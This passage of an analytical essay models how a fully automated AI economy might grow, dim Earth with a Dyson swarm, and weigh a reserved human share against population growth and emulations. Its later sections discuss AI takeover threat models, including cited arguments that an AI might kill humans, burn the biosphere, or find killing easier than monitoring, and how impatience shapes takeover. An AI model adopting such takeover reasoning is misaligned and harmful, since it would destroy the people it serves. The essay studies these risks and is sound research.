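Consumption affects growth far more than the cost of robots does. The cost has little effect because a $30,000 robot that works nonstop and replaces $30-an-hour labor pays for itself in about six weeks. In Binder's shorter article, an economy that reinvests half its output and consumes the rest doubles every 20 months.

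These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of machinery. Today's economy has few robots and not many of the machine tools that would make them, so Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and two more years to double again. Later growth could be faster than the table implies if production methods improve. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. It suggests a rough limit on doubling times of days or weeks, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

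Binder's study lists a 2025 model by Epoch AI among several that find similar growth rates under full automation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the estimates assume full automation and Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two methods. Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier reviewed the objections to such growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They judged it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would block it this century, because the economy is so far from them. Earth's heat limit is much closer than the limits they list, such as the speed of light. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach 2,000 terawatts in 18 years, which leaves some time for explosive growth on Earth, but not much.

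Many economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" hold growth back. When production needs many tasks, the ones that machines cannot do limit total output, however cheap the others become. If every new building needs a human inspector, robot builders cannot put up more buildings than the inspectors can visit. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's findings that output might be 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Economists' estimates vary widely, though. Wachter and Wachter (2026) expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk around that figure.

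Binder replies that if humans must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so output can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. Binder expects that machines will probably be able to do that task too by then. But a 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings. It would raise energy use to 400 terawatts, and today's human use would still be 5% of that. If the last task were never automated, the human share might never fall much below that level. People would then hardly need a pension, because their labor would be the scarce input and would earn high wages.

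Much of the dispute is therefore about whether full automation will happen. Binder's study describes the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that it won't. If it does, a doubling time of one to two years seems a reasonable central estimate once the initial shortage of robots is over.

### An economy that uses much of the Sun's output

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 1.9 × 10^13 times the 20 terawatts humanity uses. Power use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level. An economy could collect this energy with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Fuel from Earth couldn't substitute for sunlight, because fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day.

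The table below assumes that energy use grows as fast as output and that the doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years from 20 to 2,000 terawatts | Years from 20 terawatts to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Automated economy, most output reinvested | 7 | 44 |
| 2 years | Automated economy with more consumption | 13 | 88 |
| 4.6 years | Recent growth of data centers | 31 | 204 |
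| 10 years | Growth of 7% a year | 68 | 450 |
| 32 years | World energy use since 1964 | 215 | 1,430 |

Better technology could shorten these times. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the economy, starting from a doubling time of one year and stopping at the rats' six weeks, the economy would match the Sun's output in about nine years instead of 44. On the other hand, the data-center row applies the growth rate of a small industry to all energy use. Data centers used 50 gigawatts in 2024, and growing at 15% a year, they would need about 40 years just to reach the 20 terawatts the world uses today.

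Once an economy uses all of the Sun's light, 20 terawatts is about 5 parts in 100 trillion of its energy. Preserving Earth takes far more. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is

(R / 2d)^2

where R is Earth's radius (6,370 kilometres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million kilometres). This gives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion, the figure behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune. It is nearly 9,000 times as much energy as people use now.

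### How a growing swarm would dim Earth

Drescher calculates when a Dyson swarm would start to block Earth's sunlight, using a design that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. Machines take Mercury apart and turn about half of its mass into mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Mining, processing and launching a batch of material takes five years, and the mirrors already in place power the next batches. The work takes 31 years, and the machines move most of the material in the last four.

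The fraction of sunlight Earth loses is roughly the fraction of the sphere around the Sun that the mirrors cover. In Drescher's calculation, sunlight on Earth is essentially unchanged through year 27 and a few percent lower by the end of year 28. Nearly all of the loss comes in the final two or three years.

Any swarm that grows exponentially gives similarly little warning. Sunlight falls by 2%, enough to cool the climate seriously, less than six doublings before the swarm is complete. By then the economy would be using more than a hundred billion times as much energy as the world does today. So in this stage the human share becomes tiny long before the dimming starts, and decades of normal sunlight would be no evidence that it would continue.

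A complete swarm of this kind would end photosynthesis. In this design, two-thirds of the captured energy becomes waste heat, which the swarm has to radiate away as infrared. Some of that would reach Earth and keep the surface far warmer than deep space, though probably still frozen. Drescher overlooks this heat and expects the surface to cool toward the temperature of space. Plants would die in either case, because they can't live on infrared.

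Drescher suggests two ways to avoid the shading. Builders could leave an empty band around the plane of Earth's orbit, which Drescher estimates would reduce the swarm's area by 0.004%. Or they could give the collectors thrusters, so each one moves aside when it is about to pass between Earth and the Sun. The gap at any moment would then be only about 5 parts in 10 billion of the sphere.

Both estimates treat the Sun as a point, which makes them too low. The Sun looks half a degree wide from Earth, so a gap at Mercury's distance must be about 850,000 kilometres across for the whole disc to be visible from Earth. Such a gap would take up 14 parts in a million of the sphere, about 30,000 times Drescher's figure, and an empty band of that width would take up 0.7%. Collectors in ordinary orbits also couldn't keep the band empty, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit.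 They would instead have to time their crossings to miss the line between Earth and the Sun, or turn edge-on as they passed it. The loss could still fall almost to 4.5 parts in 10 billion if a second set of collectors, farther out, caught the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth.

Even the larger figures are small, but somebody has to design the whole swarm so that light reaches Earth, and then maintain it. Drescher points out that failed collectors would drift and gradually block the light again. Leaving a gap isn't always enough, either. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* describes a calculation that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C by trapping heat.

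### An economy that spreads to other stars

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. The energy available within a distance R grows with the volume, as R^3. To keep growing at a rate r, the economy has to push its frontier outward at a speed of rR/3, which reaches the speed of light, c, when

R = 3c / r

At 15% growth a year, this happens 20 light-years from the Sun. With a doubling time of one year, it happens at 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to slow down almost as soon as it left the solar system. After its frontier had moved outward at nearly the speed of light for 1,000 years, its next doubling would take about 260 more years.

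Growth of 1% a year could continue out to 300 light-years. That region gives off about 440,000 times as much light as the Sun, given the density of stars that Nachtrieb and Smith assume. The table uses it as an example of the third stage.

| Human budget | Share of a 2,000-terawatt economy on Earth | Share of the Sun's output | Share of all starlight within 300 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present use, 20 terawatts | 1% | 5 × 10^-14 | 1 × 10^-19 |
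| Rich-country use, 80 terawatts | 4% | 2 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-19 |
| Lavish use, 8,000 terawatts | More than the total | 2 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| All of Earth's sunlight, 174,000 terawatts | Not applicable | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1 × 10^-15 |

The shares could fall much further, since the Milky Way has over a hundred billion stars and the reachable universe (the galaxies that spacecraft leaving now could still reach) contains billions of galaxies. But the last column is less relevant to humanity's position than it seems, because machines around a star 300 light-years away have no practical use for Earth's sunlight. Machines in the solar system do, and to leave Earth lit they must give up the same 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output however many other stars the economy has reached.

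## Testing whether human needs would stay small

The tiny shares calculated so far are based on a human budget that stays constant while the AI economy grows. But that budget could grow if there were more people, if people lived much longer, or if they enlarged or copied their minds. Even a slowly growing budget eventually exceeds any fixed supply if it grows for long enough.

### More people

Suppose that 10 billion people use 10 kilowatts each, a human budget of 100 terawatts, and that the population grows by 1% a year, slightly faster than it does now. After t years the budget is

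100 terawatts × 1.01^t

The budget reaches 2,000 terawatts after about 300 years, enough to warm Earth as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide if people released the heat there. After 1,000 years it is about 21,000 times its starting size, or 12 times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. After about 2,900 years it equals the Sun's whole output. Matter would run out slightly earlier if each person's habitat took 1,000 tonnes, because the population after 2,900 years would need 14 times the mass of all the planets. Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 0.1% a year, the budget matches the Sun's output after 29,000 years.

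Settling other stars doesn't help for long, because the speed of light keeps the volume a civilization occupies from growing faster than the cube of time. Even if stars were everywhere as dense as they are near the Sun, a population growing at 1% a year would need all the starlight inside the frontier after about 5,100 years. Expanding at the speed of light therefore gains only about 2,200 years.

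Eric Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that exponential growth "will outrun cubic growth as easily as it would linear," a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *The Cassandra Prophecy Population Problem*. Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) applies the same limit to economic growth. An AI economy that doubles every year or two at first outgrows any human population, so the human share falls. Once the economy can grow only as fast as its frontier allows, a population still growing at 1% a year outgrows it, and the human share rises again.

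### Falling birth rates

Current evidence suggests that the world's population will eventually shrink. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

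Some newer estimates are lower. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the two economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data, 37 countries had 9.3% fewer births than the United Nations had projected. A US Census Bureau report found that 71% of people lived in countries at or below replacement fertility in 2023, up from 45% in 2013 (described in Inland News Today's *Worldwide population hits 'tipping point' earlier than expected*, 2026).

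Births can fall temporarily because women are having children later, so *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) looks at how many children each generation of women has over a lifetime. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 70% as large as the one before, and 10 billion people would become about 350 million after ten generations. *Long-term population projections* (2024) shows that the size of any eventual stable population would depend on when fertility starts to rise back towards replacement.

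An AI economy might raise fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that fertility is low because a society of large organizations and formal credentials makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. If nobody needed a career and robots did most of the childcare, much of that difficulty could disappear. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *Terra Incognita*, they acknowledge that AI or a change in the makeup of the population could reverse the trend. Money alone seems to do little. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Parents in Singapore still have to work, though, so this is weak evidence about a world where nobody has to.

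### Whether large families would take over

If people who want large families pass that preference on to their children, they should become a growing part of the population and eventually raise the average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, added this effect to the United Nations' forecasting method. Their equation for the change in average fertility over one generation is

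change = h² × (θ − f)

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the size of the family that the average child grows up in, and h² is heritability, the fraction of the variation in fertility that comes from genes. θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, it is larger by exactly one. At their heritability of 0.3, inheritance therefore adds 0.3 children per woman in every generation, without limit.

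On these assumptions, the world's fertility rate in 2100 is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and its population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. But the assumed effect may be much too strong. The equation implies that people have 0.3 more children for each additional sibling they have. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds only about 4% higher fertility per sibling, or less than 0.1 children. In France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. If fertility starts at 1.5 children per woman and there is no further cultural decline, a gain of 0.3 per generation restores replacement fertility in about 60 years, while a gain of 0.08 takes over 200.

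In an earlier forecast of this kind, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a then-recent rise in developed countries' birth rates was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but that return has not happened.

Inheritance doesn't guarantee growth even in theory. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, divide a population into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. If children of the low type never switch, the population eventually shrinks whenever

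p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters per high-fertility woman and p is the fraction of them who keep their mother's preference. In a richer example some children switch in each direction. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and 80% of these stay high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters and a quarter of these switch to the high type. This population ends up shrinking by about 1.3% per generation. The result is delicate, since it would grow by about 4% per generation if 85% of the high-fertility daughters stayed instead of 80%. A group whose women had three daughters each could grow while losing almost two-thirds of them.

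In practice, fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. Arenberg and colleagues find declines in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, and in each of 16 groups within India. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but family sizes in both groups fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Low fertility may not last, though. A model by Kolk and colleagues, reviewed in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, predicts that high fertility will return unless new lifestyles that favor small families keep appearing.

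In *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is suspicious of the claim that selection will reverse the population decline now, since it did not reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. An author of the 2018 forecast replied that anyone who expects culture to drive a long decline must explain how it can keep offsetting selection, whose effect accumulates. Both points seem fair. Population growth is unlikely to strain the human budget in the next century or so, but we can't safely assume that it never will when making a promise meant to last thousands of years.

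### Longer lives

Ending death from old age would increase the population much less than continued exponential growth would. A stable population of 10 billion people who live for 80 years has about 125 million births a year. If births continued at that rate and nobody died, the population would reach 135 billion after 1,000 years. That is 13.5 times its starting size, compared with 21,000 times under exponential growth. With 1.5 children per woman and no deaths, each generation would be three-quarters as large as the one before, and all later generations together would total only three times the present one.

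This assumes that people have the same number of children however long they live. If ageless couples raised two more children every century, and their children did the same, the population would double every century. That is growth of 0.7% a year, and it would exhaust the Sun's output in about 4,200 years.

### Copied minds

Hanson argued in 1994 that evolution should eventually favor people whose values lead to the largest population that technology can support. On this view, Europe's low birth rates are a temporary result of rapid change. The process is slow for ordinary humans, because a few centuries are only about a dozen generations. The economy can also grow faster than people can have babies, which lets each person get richer for a while.

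Copying emulations removes this biological limit. A copy can start work at once, without childhood or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories can make hardware. Copies also inherit the original's values almost perfectly. In Arenberg and colleagues' terms, p is close to 1 and F can be enormous. Most emulations would soon descend from the few people most willing to copy themselves and work for low wages. Hanson expected selection to favor lineages that reinvest what they earn and give up any luxury that doesn't make them more productive.

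Caplan wrote at Econlib that the Malthusian model, which he considers a "colossal failure" for biological humans, finally works once people can copy minds like software. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, similarly argues that builders can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it.

Hanson estimated that a copy run as a 7-millimetre-tall emulation, about 260 times as fast as a human brain, would use only 16 watts. The 100-terawatt budget could support about 6 trillion such copies. But if the number of one person's copies doubled every year, about as fast as a fully automated economy might grow, they would use the entire budget after 43 years.

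Copies that pay for their own hardware needn't threaten anyone else's pension, but they do if each one counts as a human with an equal claim on the human share, or if they outbid people for energy and land.

### Enhancement and satiation

People may also want more powerful minds. A human brain uses about 20 watts, as 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* notes, so on energy alone there is plenty of room for improvement. If power use rises in proportion to speed, Hanson's figures imply that an emulation could think a million times as fast as a human on about 60 kilowatts, six times what a rich-country lifestyle uses now.

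Even a very high fixed standard of enhancement can eventually require only a tiny fraction of an economy's output. Suppose everyone wants to match an AI system that runs on a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Supplying a gigawatt to each of 8 billion people would take 8 million terawatts, which is 46 times the sunlight reaching Earth but only about 2 parts in 100 million of the Sun's output.

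Keeping up with the leading AI systems is different, because their resources grow with the economy. If each of those systems uses a billionth of the economy's energy, 8 billion people would need eight times the economy's total energy to match them, however large the economy becomes. A person who wants to think for as long as those systems do faces the same problem if the systems are storing energy to keep running after the stars have burned out. Premise 1 fails for anyone whose idea of a good life includes being as capable as the most capable minds.

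Existing evidence on satiation concerns more ordinary wants. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s and is now about a fifth lower, although real income per person has more than doubled since then. More efficient machines and imports of energy-intensive goods explain part of this decline, but it also suggests that people don't keep buying more heating and driving in proportion to their income. The very rich are a partial exception, since billionaires' yachts use a lot of energy.

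The evidence on happiness gives less support to satiation. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year. In a 2023 reanalysis with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers, Kahneman found that happiness levels off only for the least happy fifth or so. For most people, it keeps rising with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income adds roughly the same amount of happiness, so an extra dollar always adds some, but less as income grows.

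The evidence suggests that most people will use only a limited amount of heating, food and travel, and a budget of 10 kilowatts to 1 megawatt per person probably covers it. We can infer almost nothing from it about demand for enhancement, because nobody has yet been able to buy a much larger mind. If that became possible, even a small minority with unlimited ambitions could want more than everyone else combined.

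### Four ways to provide for newcomers

Any lasting arrangement needs a rule for new people, whether born or copied. The table applies four rules to 10 billion people. Under the first three, the population grows by 1% a year. The third assumes the AI economy already uses all of the Sun's output and grows no further.

| Rule | What a newcomer gets | Result after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 100 terawatts, divided equally | An equal part, at the expense of everyone else | 0.5 watts each |
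| Fixed amount of 10 kilowatts per person | 10 kilowatts, at the expense of the AI economy | 10 kilowatts each, 2.1 million terawatts in total |
| A millionth of the AI economy's energy, divided equally | An equal part, at the expense of everyone else | 1.8 megawatts each, down from 38 gigawatts |
| Fixed total of 100 terawatts, with births and copies limited to replacing deaths | 10 kilowatts, but most possible newcomers never exist | 10 kilowatts each, 100 terawatts in total |

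Dividing a fixed total equally works only if the population stays roughly constant. Otherwise, after about 460 years, each person's share of energy falls below the 100 watts a body needs. Equal division also rewards those who reproduce most, since nearly all of the energy for their offspring comes from other people's shares. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes how such a common pool leads population to grow until resources run out. Bostrom's alternative is for parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources. In *niknoble's Shortform*, niknoble worries that newcomers could shrink each person's share, and a commenter replies that if those who create new people have to support them, only their own shares shrink.

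This protects other families but not the children. If every couple in a family has four children and divides its property equally among them, holdings per person halve each generation, and 10 kilowatts per person falls below 100 watts in seven generations. Descendants might then resemble the "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings" in a Bostrom passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, though surrounded by very advanced technology.

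A fixed amount per person treats newcomers best, and at birth rates like today's it would take only a small share of output for a long time. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide who counts as a person. If every copy of a person qualified for 10 kilowatts, one person whose copies doubled every year would be entitled to the Sun's whole output after 75 years.

A share that grows with the economy is the only one of the four rules that lets people's resources keep pace with those of AI systems. In the table, people still have far more than they need for comfort even when there are 21,000 times as many of them. But this surplus is temporary if population keeps growing faster than the economy, and the fraction of output the AI economy gives up no longer shrinks over time.

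Limits on reproduction stop the dilution only if they hold everywhere and indefinitely. The population could still grow under such limits. If nobody died and each couple had two children, it would grow in proportion to time. If the volume of settled space grew with the cube of time, each person's resources would then grow with the square of time, until the expansion of the universe made the remaining galaxies unreachable.

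Limits on reproduction would be hard to enforce, especially for copies, which people could make and hide with the help of cryptography. In a 2006 debate with Hughes, a bioethicist who wanted more redistribution, Hanson argued that high wages for emulations would require preventing most of them from existing, through population controls far harsher than China's. He also suggested that the poorest of all might be the emulations kept from existing. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he objects that strong limits on reproduction would remove the selection that keeps cultures healthy. Whether forgoing this population growth is a moral loss is a separate question from whether the limits would keep the human budget small.

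A combination of rules looks more workable than any single one. Every child born in the ordinary way could receive a fixed amount, while anyone who wanted to make a copy would first have to set aside enough to support it. At today's birth rates the guarantee would cost little for centuries, and copying would not reduce anyone else's support. The distinction between births and copies would become harder to defend if people could use artificial wombs and robot carers to raise children by the thousand.

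## Calculating what the reserved resources cost the AI economy

The human share leaves out part of the cost of supporting people, because an economy that has to work around them also grows more slowly. For an AI economy that will eventually spread through the reachable universe, the total cost, as a fraction of everything it could ever use, is roughly

cost = s + d × T

where s is the fraction of those resources that people keep, T is the number of years by which looking after people delays the expansion, and d is the fraction that slips out of reach in each year of delay.

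### Why the delay costs more than the resources

Delay has a permanent cost because the expansion of space keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and that this limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so

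d = 3 / 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10^-10

or roughly one part in 5 billion a year. That is about 3 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach. Losing 1% of the total would take 50 million years, and losing 20% about a billion. Ord finds similar fractions for slower spacecraft, as long as they can manage at least 2% of the speed of light. The volume that spacecraft can reach also depends on the cube of their speed, so a year's delay costs about as much as flying 2 centimetres per second below the speed of light.

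Reserving resources for people is a far smaller loss to the AI economy than delay. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. If the number is 10^22, the middle of that range, letting people keep the whole Sun makes s about 10^-22. One second of delay loses nearly 60,000 times as much. People would have to keep about 150 billion stars for the loss to equal that from a month's delay.

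Energy that people use early on causes delay too, because the economy can't reinvest it. Suppose an AI economy uses E terawatts, gives people a fixed h terawatts, and would double every D years if it reinvested everything. Compared with an economy that has no people to support, it ends up behind by

lag = −D × log2(1 − h/E)

If the AI economy doubles every year, giving people 20 of its 2,000 terawatts puts it about five days behind. If the support starts when the economy uses only 200 terawatts, the lag is eight weeks. In both cases the lag soon stops growing, because 20 terawatts becomes a negligible part of the total.

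Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Some evidence casts doubt on that model, and without the acceleration these limits might not apply. The figures also leave out the fuel that stars burn while nobody uses their light. A star like the Sun burns about one part in 10 billion of its lifetime supply each year, so including this wouldn't change the order of magnitude.

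### Published estimates of the cost

The best-known estimate comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year".

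At Ord's rate, the fraction lost to a one-month delay is 1.5 × 10^-11, which is well inside Christiano's range. The ends of the range correspond to delays of about five and a half years and two days. Christiano added that people who expect a much more abrupt takeoff should expect a delay of hours or days. A faster takeoff would shorten the delay because machines that can rebuild a planet's industry in weeks can presumably also build shelters very quickly.

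In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion below it, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how long an AI would have to delay its growth to keep people alive. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Leaving Earth intact would mean doing more of the growth in space, which would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. If the AI kept people only as uploads, it would have to wait just long enough to scan their brains. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose less than one billionth of long-run resources by preserving Earth, and closer to one trillionth by keeping people as uploads.

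The table converts these delays at Ord's rate. The two days for uploads is the delay that one trillionth implies.

| What the AI economy preserves | Delay | Fraction of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as uploads only | 2 days | 1 × 10^-12 | 0.02 |
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 0.25 |
| Earth, probable limit | 1 year | 1.8 × 10^-10 | 3 |
| Earth, outer limit | 3 years | 5.5 × 10^-10 | 9 |

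The first row is the least certain. Greenblatt also says that scanning people and sheltering them might take about the same amount of time, and that keeping people physically alive could cost between one and a thousand times as much as uploading them.

None of these delays comes from a detailed model, and a month for shelters looks optimistic. Unless the AI builds the shelters where people already live, it would have to move 8 billion people in 30 days, or about 270 million a day. But the conclusion would hold even with a ten-year delay, since the AI economy would lose only about 2 parts in a billion.

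### Harvesting the biosphere and guarding against humans

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans can harvest energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. He is responding to the argument, sometimes made, that an AI would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere.

Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that square metre. Even if this held for Earth's whole surface, a generous assumption because oceans contain little living matter, the Sun would emit as much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. But an economy of 2,000 terawatts could run on that energy for more than two years. Burning the biosphere could therefore speed up early growth, which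 Soares argues would yield extra galaxies. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error. Saving a whole year would gain only one part in 5 billion, but an AI with no reason to spare the biosphere would still take that gain, so the two views are compatible.

Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever. A reply in the same discussion points out that several AI police officers per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. If each of 8 billion people had ten guards that used 10 kilowatts each, the guards would need 800 terawatts. That is about 2 trillionths of the Sun's output, but 40% of a 2,000-terawatt economy. By the formula above, providing these guards from the time the economy uses 2,000 terawatts would put it about nine months behind. How much security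 burdens the economy therefore depends heavily on how early the AI has to start providing it.

The low estimates have not changed Soares's forecast. He and Yudkowsky still say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book, that the most likely outcome of rushing ahead is that AI consumes Earth for resources.

### How impatience changes the price

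The estimates so far assume that whoever controls the AI economy cares as much about a galaxy settled in 10 billion years as about one settled tomorrow. If the controller instead discounts future benefits at a rate r per year, postponing everything by a month costs

1 − e^(−r/12)

of the total value, or roughly r/12 when r is small. Christiano notes that one trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, which implies a total of $100 trillion. The last column puts each cost on the same scale.

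| How the controller values time | Cost of a month's delay | The same fraction of $100 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1.5 × 10^-11 | $1,500 |
| Discounts at 1% a year | 0.08% | $83 billion |
| Discounts at 5% a year | 0.4% | $420 billion |
| Cares only about output on a fixed date, while the economy doubles every year | 5.6% | $5.6 trillion |

The last row follows from the one-year doubling time, since an economy that is a month behind is 2^(−1/12), or 0.944, times as large, a shortfall of 5.6%. Even when growth is fast, the delay causes little lasting loss, because the economy that started late catches up almost completely once both reach the limits of growth. The shortfall matters only to a controller with a reason to care about the economy's size on a particular date, such as a race against rivals.

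The low estimates hold only if the AIs are extremely patient. A month's delay reduces a benefit's value by less than one billionth only if the discount rate is below about 0.000001% a year, a rate at which the benefit would take nearly 60 million years to lose half its value. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the cases in which a slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the reward would come too late for them, and more likely to accept deals from humans.

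This seems right for very impatient AIs, but it doesn't help much with mildly impatient ones. An AI that discounts at 1% a year would value a takeover only about 5% less if it took five years. Yet if delayed by a month, that AI would lose a fraction of what it values more than 50 million times as large as the fraction a perfectly patient AI would lose.

### What the same resources could do for other minds

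There is also a moral objection to reserving resources. One billionth of the reachable universe is 20 galaxies, which could support enormous numbers of other minds. On this view, those who might have lived there lose out, whether or not an AI would miss the resources.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, delaying settlement by a century would lose about 10^23 lives. A month's delay would lose about 8 × 10^19, which is 10 billion times the number of people alive today. Bostrom's figures imply that a month's delay would lose nearly 10^35 lives if computers around each star ran simulated human minds instead. These are estimates of what people could have done with starlight that now goes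 unused, which is a different loss from the receding galaxies that Ord counted.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should prioritize reducing existential risk over speed. Existential risk is the chance of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom calculated that reducing this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, keeping people alive would be worth far more than a month's delay if it made a good long-term future even slightly more likely.

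The calculation also assumes that failing to create a happy person is a loss. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are instead mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom points out that speed still matters on this view, since living people may need advanced technology soon to survive long enough to benefit from settling space. That is a reason to develop medicine quickly, but not a reason for an AI to kill everyone so that it can send out its spacecraft a month earlier.

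### Minds that benefit more from resources

The moral objection is stronger if other minds would gain more from the same resources than humans do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything.

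One way a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary is by needing few resources to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, this would be a strong reason to favor the digital minds when energy is scarce. In that example, the same energy supports 120 times as many digital minds as humans, and the ratio could be much higher. By Hanson's estimate, the 10 kilowatts that support one person at a rich-country standard could run about 160,000 brain emulations at human speed.

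Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or sexual encounter can improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and designers of digital minds would not have to copy that imbalance. On theories that equate well-being with satisfied preferences, designers could also raise well-being by creating minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

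Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, so a faster mind doesn't necessarily produce more experience per watt. But speed lets a mind that already exists turn extra resources into thousands of years of life, which gives it a claim to those resources even on a person-affecting view.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an EA Forum essay, objects that the paper seems to conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals who are better than any human at converting resources into well-being, but their first reason for expecting them is that digital minds can multiply quickly. The distinction affects how we calculate the cost of reserving resources for humans. On most views, a single mind with an enormous capacity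 for well-being has a claim to resources once it exists. The possibility of creating a trillion ordinary minds counts against reserving resources for humans only for someone who thinks we have reason to create those minds.

### The case for a mixed allocation

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, C may be at least 90% as good as A, because 0.01% of an astronomically large economy would still make every human extremely rich.

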